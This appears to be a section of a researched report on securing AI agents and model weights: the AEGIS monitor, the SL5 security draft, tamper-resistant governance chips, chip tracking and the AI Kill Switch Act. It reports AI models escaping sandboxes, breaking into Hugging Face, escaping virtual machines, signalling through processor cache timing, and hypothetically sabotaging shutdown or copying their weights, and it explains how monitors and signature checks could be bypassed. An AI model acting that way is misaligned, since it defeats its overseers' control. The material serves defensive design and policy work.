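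AEGIS gives each agent a profile that sets out which files it may read, which tools and network addresses it may use, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

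A monitor on each computer records when the agent opens files, starts programs or uses the network. Every second, it signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent delayed reports. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it, or end its job and revoke its credentials.

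The central verifier can also compare agents, since each might look harmless when examined separately. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert because the two could be passing data between projects.

Li, Niu and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to steal data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. In a separate test on recorded attacks, a network filter, a file monitor and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four, while a system that analysed each agent separately detected none.

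The detection delay was half a second because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval between reports. With reports every ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. The agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but an agent with a connection of one gigabit per second could send about 60 megabytes in half a second. A password or encryption key fits easily into 50 bytes, so a limit enforced before each transfer would be safer for secrets that small.

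AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows. This is encouraging but doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the actions were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of actions a day would trigger hundreds of false alarms. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In a worst-case test that only opened or read files, monitoring increased the running time by 24% to 28%.

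AEGIS also depends partly on recognising known attacks. Li, Niu and colleagues stress that its rules define what is allowed and do not search for malicious patterns. However, when they turned off an optional layer that recognises suspicious instructions, AEGIS missed the compromised tool in the controlled test. That layer is off by default. They also acknowledge that the profile limits the guarantee, because AEGIS does not treat anything the profile permits as a violation. They recommend that people review profiles wherever security matters most.

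The signed evidence is weaker than a TEE's report in one respect. It comes from a program on an ordinary operating system, so an attacker with full control of the computer could falsify it. Li, Niu and colleagues assume that the kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler can be trusted. A company could combine the two approaches by including the monitor in the software that a TEE measures. The hardware would then attest to the monitor, which would produce the evidence about the agent. The monitor would have to run inside the TEE, because the TEE's isolation keeps out administrators and their monitoring tools.

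Even this combination would probably miss the invoice agent's redirected payment, because the agent would be allowed to read the invoice and connect to the payment system. AEGIS would record the connection and the number of bytes, but the account number would be inside an encrypted message, so the company would still have to set the recipient in advance.

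## A security standard under which accelerators run only signed code

Sealing can protect the copy of the invoice agent's weights on a customer's server, but the model's developer keeps the original. Accelerators, the chips that train and run the model, need the weights in readable form, and the developer's researchers keep changing the software that uses the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could protect the original. Under one of its rules, the accelerators that hold the most valuable models run only signed code, including the small programs that each carry out one mathematical step.

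### The attackers it should withstand

The document is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a non-profit organisation. Government specialists, data-centre companies and security engineers from AI developers took part. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being named does not necessarily mean they endorse the contents.

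SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND (2024) proposed for protecting model weights. Each level is a set of measures against one category of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND estimated, for example, that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

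The draft also treats an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out as an insider threat. Many of the same defences would hinder such a model, but this version has none designed specifically for it.

No developer has publicly committed to the draft. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the task force works directly with leading developers on practical designs.

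Those developers are still far from meeting the standard. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the report cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. Level 3 is meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders, and it already requires 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). RAND expects that a developer could introduce them within six to 12 months.

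### Inside a Weight Enclave

Under the draft, a developer builds a network with no connection to the internet and places one or more Weight Enclaves inside it. A Weight Enclave is an isolated group of machines, all in one facility, that holds the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, fine-tuning and running the models happen there, as does interpretability research, in which people examine a model's internal values to learn how it works.

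The enclave uses a strict allow-list. Developers must test and sign all code before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. An agent's new script therefore can't run there. Under the draft, the model runs in the enclave and sends its script out as text, and a confined machine in the surrounding network runs it. An AI research system could try hundreds of experiments a day this way without waiting for anyone to sign the code.

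This is one of the better ways to handle unapproved scripts, because they never run on a machine that holds the weights. It works for experiments on smaller models or on data, but an experiment that changes the protected model itself still needs signed code.

### Signed operators in the wrong order

An ordinary computer, called the host, sends an accelerator one task after another. Each task runs an operator, a small program that might multiply two tables of numbers or copy a result. Control SI-7(15) requires the accelerator to verify a signature on all code, including every operator, before running it.

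The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, whose version of SI-7(15) requires a software check only before installation. The draft requires the check before execution, which also catches code altered after installation. The accelerator's firmware does the checking, so an intruder who controls the host cannot simply turn it off. The manufacturer must sign this firmware.

Signatures on single operators are not enough, as a toy model with four operators shows:

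- MULTIPLY multiplies the model's weights by numbers that the host supplies.
- TRANSFORM adjusts the result.
- CHOOSE picks the next word of the answer.
- EXPORT copies the latest result to the host.

In normal use, the host runs them in this order and receives one word. Suppose the weights are a table with 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second. An intruder on the host runs MULTIPLY with the input (1, 0) and then goes straight to EXPORT. The result is

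(3 × 1 + 5 × 0, 2 × 1 + 7 × 0) = (3, 2),

which is the first column of the weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second column, (5, 7), so the intruder has the whole model after two rounds. Both operators had valid signatures. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and it resembles the pairs of certified skills that can leak an invoice only when an agent has both.

The draft suggests two defences. In the first, the accelerator's firmware stores the approved order of operators and compares each task with it. EXPORT may follow CHOOSE but not MULTIPLY, so the firmware refuses the intruder's second task. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as an example of firmware that attests to the sequence of tasks.

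The second defence is to sign only fused programs, which combine several operators into one. A fused version of the toy model would take the input, do all four steps and return a word. The host could no longer stop halfway, and it would have no separate EXPORT to misuse. Reviewers would still have to check the fused programs against one another, because the host could extract the weights if one program left them in memory that another could export.

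Sequence checks need firmware that the chip's manufacturer must write or at least sign. Fused programs do not need this firmware, but they are harder to write, and changing only TRANSFORM requires a new version of the whole program. The draft leaves open whether either method is feasible for the work developers actually do. Interpretability is probably the hardest case, because its researchers want to see the intermediate results that a fused program hides. They could analyse those results inside the enclave and take out only a summary.

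Current chips also do not meet the draft's requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the host's main processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Attackers with a state's resources could afford the interposers that broke several of those TEEs. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to negotiate with chip makers while a chip is still being designed. They also want developers to test a sample of the finished accelerators to confirm that the firmware rejects unsigned code.

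### What may leave the enclave

The draft limits destinations by network and does not list individual recipients. An enclave can exchange code, questions and answers with the surrounding network through a controlled boundary, but it has no network link to the internet and no direct link to another enclave. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

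Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large for that limit, such as a copy of a model for another site, must travel on encrypted physical media. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, and if the operation involves weights, at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest clearance. The draft suggests enforcing this with split secrets, so that neither person can act alone.

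Developers must also continuously verify the accelerators' attestations and keep tamper-evident logs of these checks. At the boundary, they should account for the bandwidth used and look for data hidden in ordinary traffic. The draft also requires shielded racks, partly in case an advanced model tries to send signals by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

### Why the cap protects large files

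The cap works without recognising what it is slowing down. If S is the size of a file and B is the highest permitted rate, the file needs at least

t = S / B

to leave. The draft sets no value for B, so the rates below are only examples. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, and the weights are assumed to take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 0.1 megabit per second |
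|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| Compressed weights | 250 gigabytes | 23 days | 7.6 months |
| A large software project | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| A short script | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

To delay the script for 93 days as well, the developer would have to limit output to one byte every 13 minutes, which would make the model unusable. The script would at first reach only the surrounding network, so a thief would need another way to get it out of the building. But the draft also aims to protect research ideas and software that could help a rival build a similar model, and many of these are so small that the cap does almost nothing to protect them.

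Even for weights, the higher rate looks too generous. An attacker prepared to work for years can wait 93 days, and a compressed copy would take less time and may work nearly as well as the original. At the lower rate, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the full copy was out. The attacker would also have to share the line with legitimate traffic. Keeping the stolen weights to 1% of the traffic to avoid notice would take about 25 years for the uncompressed copy, even at the higher rate.

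A lower cap also slows the developer's own work. A model writing 120 characters a second uses about 120 bytes a second, so the higher rate would support about 1,000 copies writing at once and the lower rate about 100. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes models are much larger than the outputs people need from them, an assumption that could hold less well for a laboratory with thousands of AI researchers. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

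The cap does not depend on signatures. If someone got a malicious operator signed, it could read the weights but could not send them across the boundary any faster. Physical media are the exception, since a few disks could hold the whole model. Protection then depends on encryption and on the people who approve the transfer.

### Slower research and trusted signers

A researcher who can edit an operator and run it immediately might try ten versions in a day. If testing and signing took one day per version, and each version depended on the last result, the same work would take two weeks. The draft limits this delay by letting unreviewed code run in confined environments outside the enclave, but work on the weights themselves would face the full delay. Training across several sites might become impossible, because enclaves can exchange large files only on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues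 offer one admittedly speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day.

Outside observers expect similar drawbacks. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter supply chains and less employee access, steps that could slow model development. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* repeats an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He said that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense.

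The draft partly addresses Adler's point, since its isolated network can include a remote office in a city such as San Francisco. But the office would have to meet the same building rules as the data centre, including double-doored entrances, shielding, no wireless devices and, wherever safety codes permit, no windows. A developer with one research office could perhaps manage this, but a developer whose staff work from home would have to change how they work.

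The scheme also concentrates trust in whoever signs code. In the toy model, a signer who approved an EXPORT operator that accepts raw weights would defeat the signature check on every accelerator that runs it. Anyone who misused a signing key could do the same. The draft requires tests before signing but lets each developer decide whether a signature needs two people's approval. Every signature probably should, given how much one bad operator could expose.

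Staff checks provide some protection. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. The developer screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as governments can, and they leave open whether level 5 is possible without government help.

Automated research would make signing even harder. If AI systems write most of the new operators, people will be under pressure to let other AI systems review them. According to the draft, attackers may plant text in outside code or data to mislead an AI reviewer. A developer could require human review for anything that runs in the enclave, but the whole laboratory might then move only as fast as its human reviewers.

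### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers have described several related controls, mostly for isolating systems. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that, to prevent leaks of model weights, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved internet access. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers both attestation for the software that runs a model and a controlled environment for building that software. It considers bringing accelerators into a TEE either by building the support into the accelerator or by connecting the accelerator to a TEE in the main processor. The SL5 draft accepts only accelerators that can protect their memory without relying on the host.

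OpenAI cut off live internet access for frontier model training after two incidents involving its own models. In July 2026, models under test escaped a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October, using a stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. Anthropic also recently began restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

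These measures mainly restrict what a model can reach, while SI-7(15) restricts which programs can access its weights, but OpenAI's tests are still useful evidence for the SL5 design. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October 2026, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. An enclave's logs could create the same kind of opening if the developer stores them outside it, so log traffic should count towards the bandwidth cap.

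The agents also escaped from virtual machines, and some communicated by changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. The SL5 draft lets developers confine AI-written experiments in physical or virtual machines. These results suggest that separate physical machines are safer for the strongest models, because programs on different machines do not share a processor's cache.

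One of the draft's ways of saving bandwidth, removing a model's reasoning before it leaves the enclave, conflicts with OpenAI's approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that look for mistakes and unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning as well as its actions. A monitor outside the enclave couldn't read reasoning that had been removed. It would have to run inside, as signed code, and every update to it would need testing and a new signature.

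## Proposals for chips that refuse uncertified AI workloads

The SL5 draft's rule on signed accelerator code would bind only the developers that adopt it, so a copy of the invoice agent on a rented server elsewhere would still run unchecked. Several researchers have therefore proposed building a check into every AI chip at the factory. The 2021 watchdogs were meant for all computers, but the later proposals focus on the chips that can train or run large models, and only a few companies make those chips.

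### Programs that carry a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed the strictest version, a chip that would run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. They call this provably compliant hardware. Unlike a signature, which identifies who approved a program, a proof establishes something about what the program does, so even an untrusted AI system could submit a program if its proof was valid.

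A program of this kind is called proof-carrying code, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1998 for much simpler properties. Suppose the invoice agent's script adds up n amounts, stored in positions 0 to n − 1 of the computer's memory. The specification requires that the script never read any other position, because that could expose another program's data. The script sets a counter i to 0. As long as i < n, it reads position i and then adds 1 to i. The proof has four steps:

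1. The counter starts at 0.
2. Each round adds 1, so i is never negative.
3. The script reads position i only after testing that i < n.
4. So 0 ≤ i < n at every read, as the specification requires.

The chip checks that each step follows from the program or from earlier steps. If someone changes the test to i ≤ n, the third step no longer matches the program, so the chip refuses to run it.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and s different symbols can form s^L strings of length L, or 10³⁰ strings for 10 symbols and a length of 30. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all, but it could check any one of them almost instantly. Mathematicians and AI systems search far more efficiently than this, but the search still takes most of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a proof checker for Metamath,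 a system of formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. They therefore propose using powerful AI to find proofs and simple, reliable hardware to check them.

A chip that runs only programs proven harmless avoids the problem in Cohen's virus proof, as an allow-list does, but it also refuses harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof.

### Specifying "safe"

The obvious objection is that nobody can yet specify what "safe" means for a large model. A rule about memory positions can be written in one line, but a rule against helping to build a weapon would have to cover everything the model might write and what each reader could do with it.

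Tegmark and Omohundro reply that many useful properties are much easier to specify, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They would start with such properties and protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the processors that run advanced AI. People would write the specifications with help from AI. They expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs.

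The reply is convincing for individual tools. A company could specify that the invoice agent's payment tool must never pay an account missing from the supplier database. A tool proved to meet that specification would block the redirected payment whatever the model wrote, and nobody would have to define "safe". The reply is weaker for the model itself, because leading agents in 2026 run on large neural networks and a chip that required a full safety proof would have to refuse all of them.

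A proof also depends on an accurate mathematical description of the chip. The interposers that defeated several TEEs changed the hardware that the software rules relied on, without breaking the rules themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the chip's rules to laws of physics, which no program can break, but that comparison does not cover changes to the hardware.

### A second processor in a sealed case

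*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called flexHEG that does not fix which rules the chip enforces. A sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a small secure processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the secure processor, which can read, encrypt, sign or block it. An interlock stops the accelerator from executing any instruction the secure processor has not permitted.

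The secure processor is programmable, so it could enforce many different rules. One would limit the computation used to train a model. Suppose one chip uses three units of computation to produce a partial result and another uses four. Each attaches a signed receipt for that amount. A third chip needs two more units to combine the results, which would bring the total to nine. If the limit is eight, the third chip's secure processor blocks the operation.

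Another rule would seal a model's weights to specified flexHEG devices, so that even other flexHEG chips could not decrypt them.

The enclosure protects the secure processor from the chip's owner. A fine conducting mesh runs through the enclosure's walls, and sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change, and the device erases its secret keys and disables the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. A battery keeps the sensors running when the device is unplugged. Because the memory is inside too, an attacker could not insert an interposer without breaching the enclosure.

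IBM and Private Machines already sell enclosures with the highest US security rating, but these hold small cryptographic processors, and AI chips give off far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that with a copper wall 2 centimetres thick, a 700-watt chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside surface. That is tolerable, though future chips may need liquid cooling inside the enclosure. Repairs are also a problem, because graphics processors often fail and a technician cannot simply open the enclosure. Several chips could share a larger enclosure, which would be quicker to design, but an attacker who opened it would have access to all of them. Petrie and colleagues do not know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures.

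### Who may change the rules

Supporters of a rule change would write new firmware for the secure processor, which would install it only with valid signatures from at least k of n authorised parties, which might be governments. The chip would stop working unless it installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months.

The choice of k involves a tradeoff. An attacker who steals k signing keys can impose a rule, while n − k + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. With five parties, this gives:

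| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to impose a rule | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against a forged rule, but it also lets a single government block every update. If updates are compulsory, such a block would stop all the chips within three months.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback for such cases, in which every chip could return at any time to a permanently approved set of minimal rules. These might only limit how many chips can work together. The fallback protects owners from being forced to accept ever stricter rules. But the invoice agent probably needs only a few chips, so it could run under the fallback without any certificate. The fallback would therefore still restrict large training runs, but not most ordinary agents.

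*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a later report by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple (2025), broadened the idea. It treats verification as the basic function and enforcement as optional. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. An owner who sets the rules could use them against thieves or a misbehaving agent, but they would not protect other people from the owner. The report also makes it optional to permanently disable a chip after tampering, although the device would still erase its keys.

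The 2025 report predicts that companies' existing demand for better protection of their models, along with current US export controls, will lead to funding for much of the work. It says early versions may have weaker security and support only simpler rules.

### Licences that expire

Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, propose a simpler scheme in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A security module on each chip would require a valid operating licence, which a regulator or the manufacturer would renew periodically. If the authorities learned that someone had smuggled the chip or broken its conditions of use, they could refuse to renew the licence.

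According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a chip can verify its licence offline and receive a new one when it next connects to the internet, or by physical delivery. An expired licence could slow the chip down or switch it off.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one way to build such a licence check into the chip. Petrie, the lead author of the flexHEG reports, proposed spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A block would renew its allowance only with a licence signed for a fresh random number, so an old licence can't be reused. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to disable many separate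 blocks, but no enclosure protects them.

An allowance can also limit the number of operations instead of the time, so the chip needs no clock. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an allowance of 7.8 × 10²¹ operations lasts 90 days at full speed, or 180 days at half speed. The owner could not extend it by setting back the date.

A licence of this kind certifies the chip and perhaps its owner, but not the program. A licensed chip would run both the approved invoice agent and an altered copy. To block the altered copy, a regulator would need something closer to flexHEG, which can examine what the chip is running.

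### From designs to working chips

Nobody has yet publicly shown a chip that does all this. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo that accompanied the first flexHEG report, set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The report mentioned an effort to build a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but the demonstration was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

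In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classed on-chip measurement of computation as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and a manufacturer could adapt them cheaply. But they were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers adapting them the weakest option against an opponent. Nobody has published how much a flexHEG chip would slow down if a second processor had to handle all its traffic.

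Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and that the chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. If serious work began in January 2027, the system would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanism.

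Ansari would also accept a lower standard of security than the memo, which requires that there be no workable way to bypass the check without destroying the chip. He recommends hardware that reveals tampering afterwards, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This is probably more realistic against states, but it requires inspectors who can visit the chips, and it would detect an uncertified agent only after it had run.

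### Tracking where chips are

US lawmakers have focused on the simpler question of whether exported chips have ended up in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect such diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The approved version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling.

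Methods for checking a chip's location range from inspections and company statements to a signal from the chip itself. The signal's timing can show the chip's maximum distance from a trusted server, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the server sends a challenge and the chip's signed reply arrives four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and uses it on another computer near the server.

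The industry initially opposed the bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

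On 30 November, NVIDIA announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 processors and that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. The site checks matter because customers run the software on their own machines and might be able to interfere with it.

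Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law at the time of the report, but it will probably pass because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

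In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out two weaknesses in the Act's March text. It allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips, and it gives the government a year to impose the requirement. Her first point is sound whatever the final wording, because an inspection announced in advance is little use against smuggling. Even perfect tracking would not certify workloads, because it would confirm where a chip is but not which agent it is running.

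### The AI Kill Switch Act

Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the government a way to have AI systems stopped without any change to the chips. It would apply to systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

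Such an operator would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, suspend particular users and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the operator to act. The operator could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

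The sponsors argue that AI systems now act in the world instead of only answering questions, so the government needs a clear procedure before an emergency. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) supports this argument with the Hugging Face incident. Moran supports continued progress in AI, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The sponsors' best argument is that a company might hesitate to switch off a profitable service, or disagree with the government about who may order the shutdown.

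Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the opposing view of Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. Thierer doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks misuse is more likely. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to systems offered to others, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A court might decide that a test ends once the agent leaves the test environment, but the revenue condition would still exclude a model that nobody could buy. Congress could fix this by covering models that companies use internally.

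An attacker who gained control of a remote stop function could also shut down services that hospitals or banks depend on, without having to attack each one. The bill limits this risk somewhat, because the government would send an order to the company instead of operating the switch itself, but an intruder could still misuse the company's own controls. A switch in the chips would be more dangerous, since one set of stolen keys could affect every customer of every AI company.

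The 2024 flexHEG report requires that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response on many chips at once, and in the 2025 version the response has no remote trigger at all. An attacker could still stop chips remotely, though more slowly, by blocking compulsory updates until the chips shut down. The fallback rules would keep small workloads running in that case.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a switch for a whole chip is too drastic because it would also interrupt other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows AI workloads gradually. The Kill Switch Act also allows slowing a system, and directs the government to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

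If the invoice agent used a covered company's hosted model, a shutdown would stop the agent at its next request. The company could not shut down a copy of the weights running on somebody else's server, so only a check in that server's chips could stop that copy.

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Otherwise its supporters will have to introduce it again.

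### Central control, privacy and older chips

The strongest argument for central control is that punishment may come too late. The flexHEG memo argues that after an AI catastrophe there might be nobody left who is able to enforce the law, so the hardware has to prevent the violation. It adds that governments will keep racing unless each can be confident that its rivals cannot break the rules. Requiring signatures from several states would stop any one of them from changing the rules alone.

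Opponents can still object that the mechanism would enforce whatever rule the signers chose. A system that blocks dangerous agents today could later block a competitor's product or a dissident's translation software. Tegmark and Omohundro would put formal limits on how people may change the rules, but somebody would have to write those limits too. The fallback rules are probably the best safeguard because they don't depend on the signers' good intentions, but they also make the scheme much less useful for certifying individual agents.

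Supporters have a better case on privacy than one might expect. A flexHEG chip would never contact anyone without its owner's permission and could work without a network connection. It could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the method. According to the memo, this would make chip registries, location tracking and inspections unnecessary.

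Critics can answer that the secure processor has access to everything the accelerator receives and produces, including customers' confidential data, so a flaw or hidden function there would be worse than in most other components. As with the 2021 watchdogs, publishing the design would not prove that a factory had built a particular chip correctly. Companies also have reason to fear that customers will distrust any monitoring. NVIDIA used to answer calls for tracking hardware by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Fleet Intelligence is not secret, since customers install it themselves, but the location data it produces are meant for government audits.

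Older chips are the hardest problem for any scheme of this kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside it for a long transition period, but expects that share to fall as new chips replace old ones. Suppose total capacity doubles every year, all new chips contain the check and nobody retires an old one. After t years, the old chips provide

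1 / 2ᵗ

of the total, or about 6% after four years. For limiting the largest training runs this is encouraging, because a developer with only old chips would fall far behind.

It is much less so for agents. The old chips' share has fallen to 6%, but they can still do as much work as all the world's AI chips could when the scheme began. The 2025 flexHEG report accepts that the mechanism could govern only the most advanced AI. The old chips will also run better agents each year as software becomes more efficient, and a copied invoice agent would need only a handful of them.
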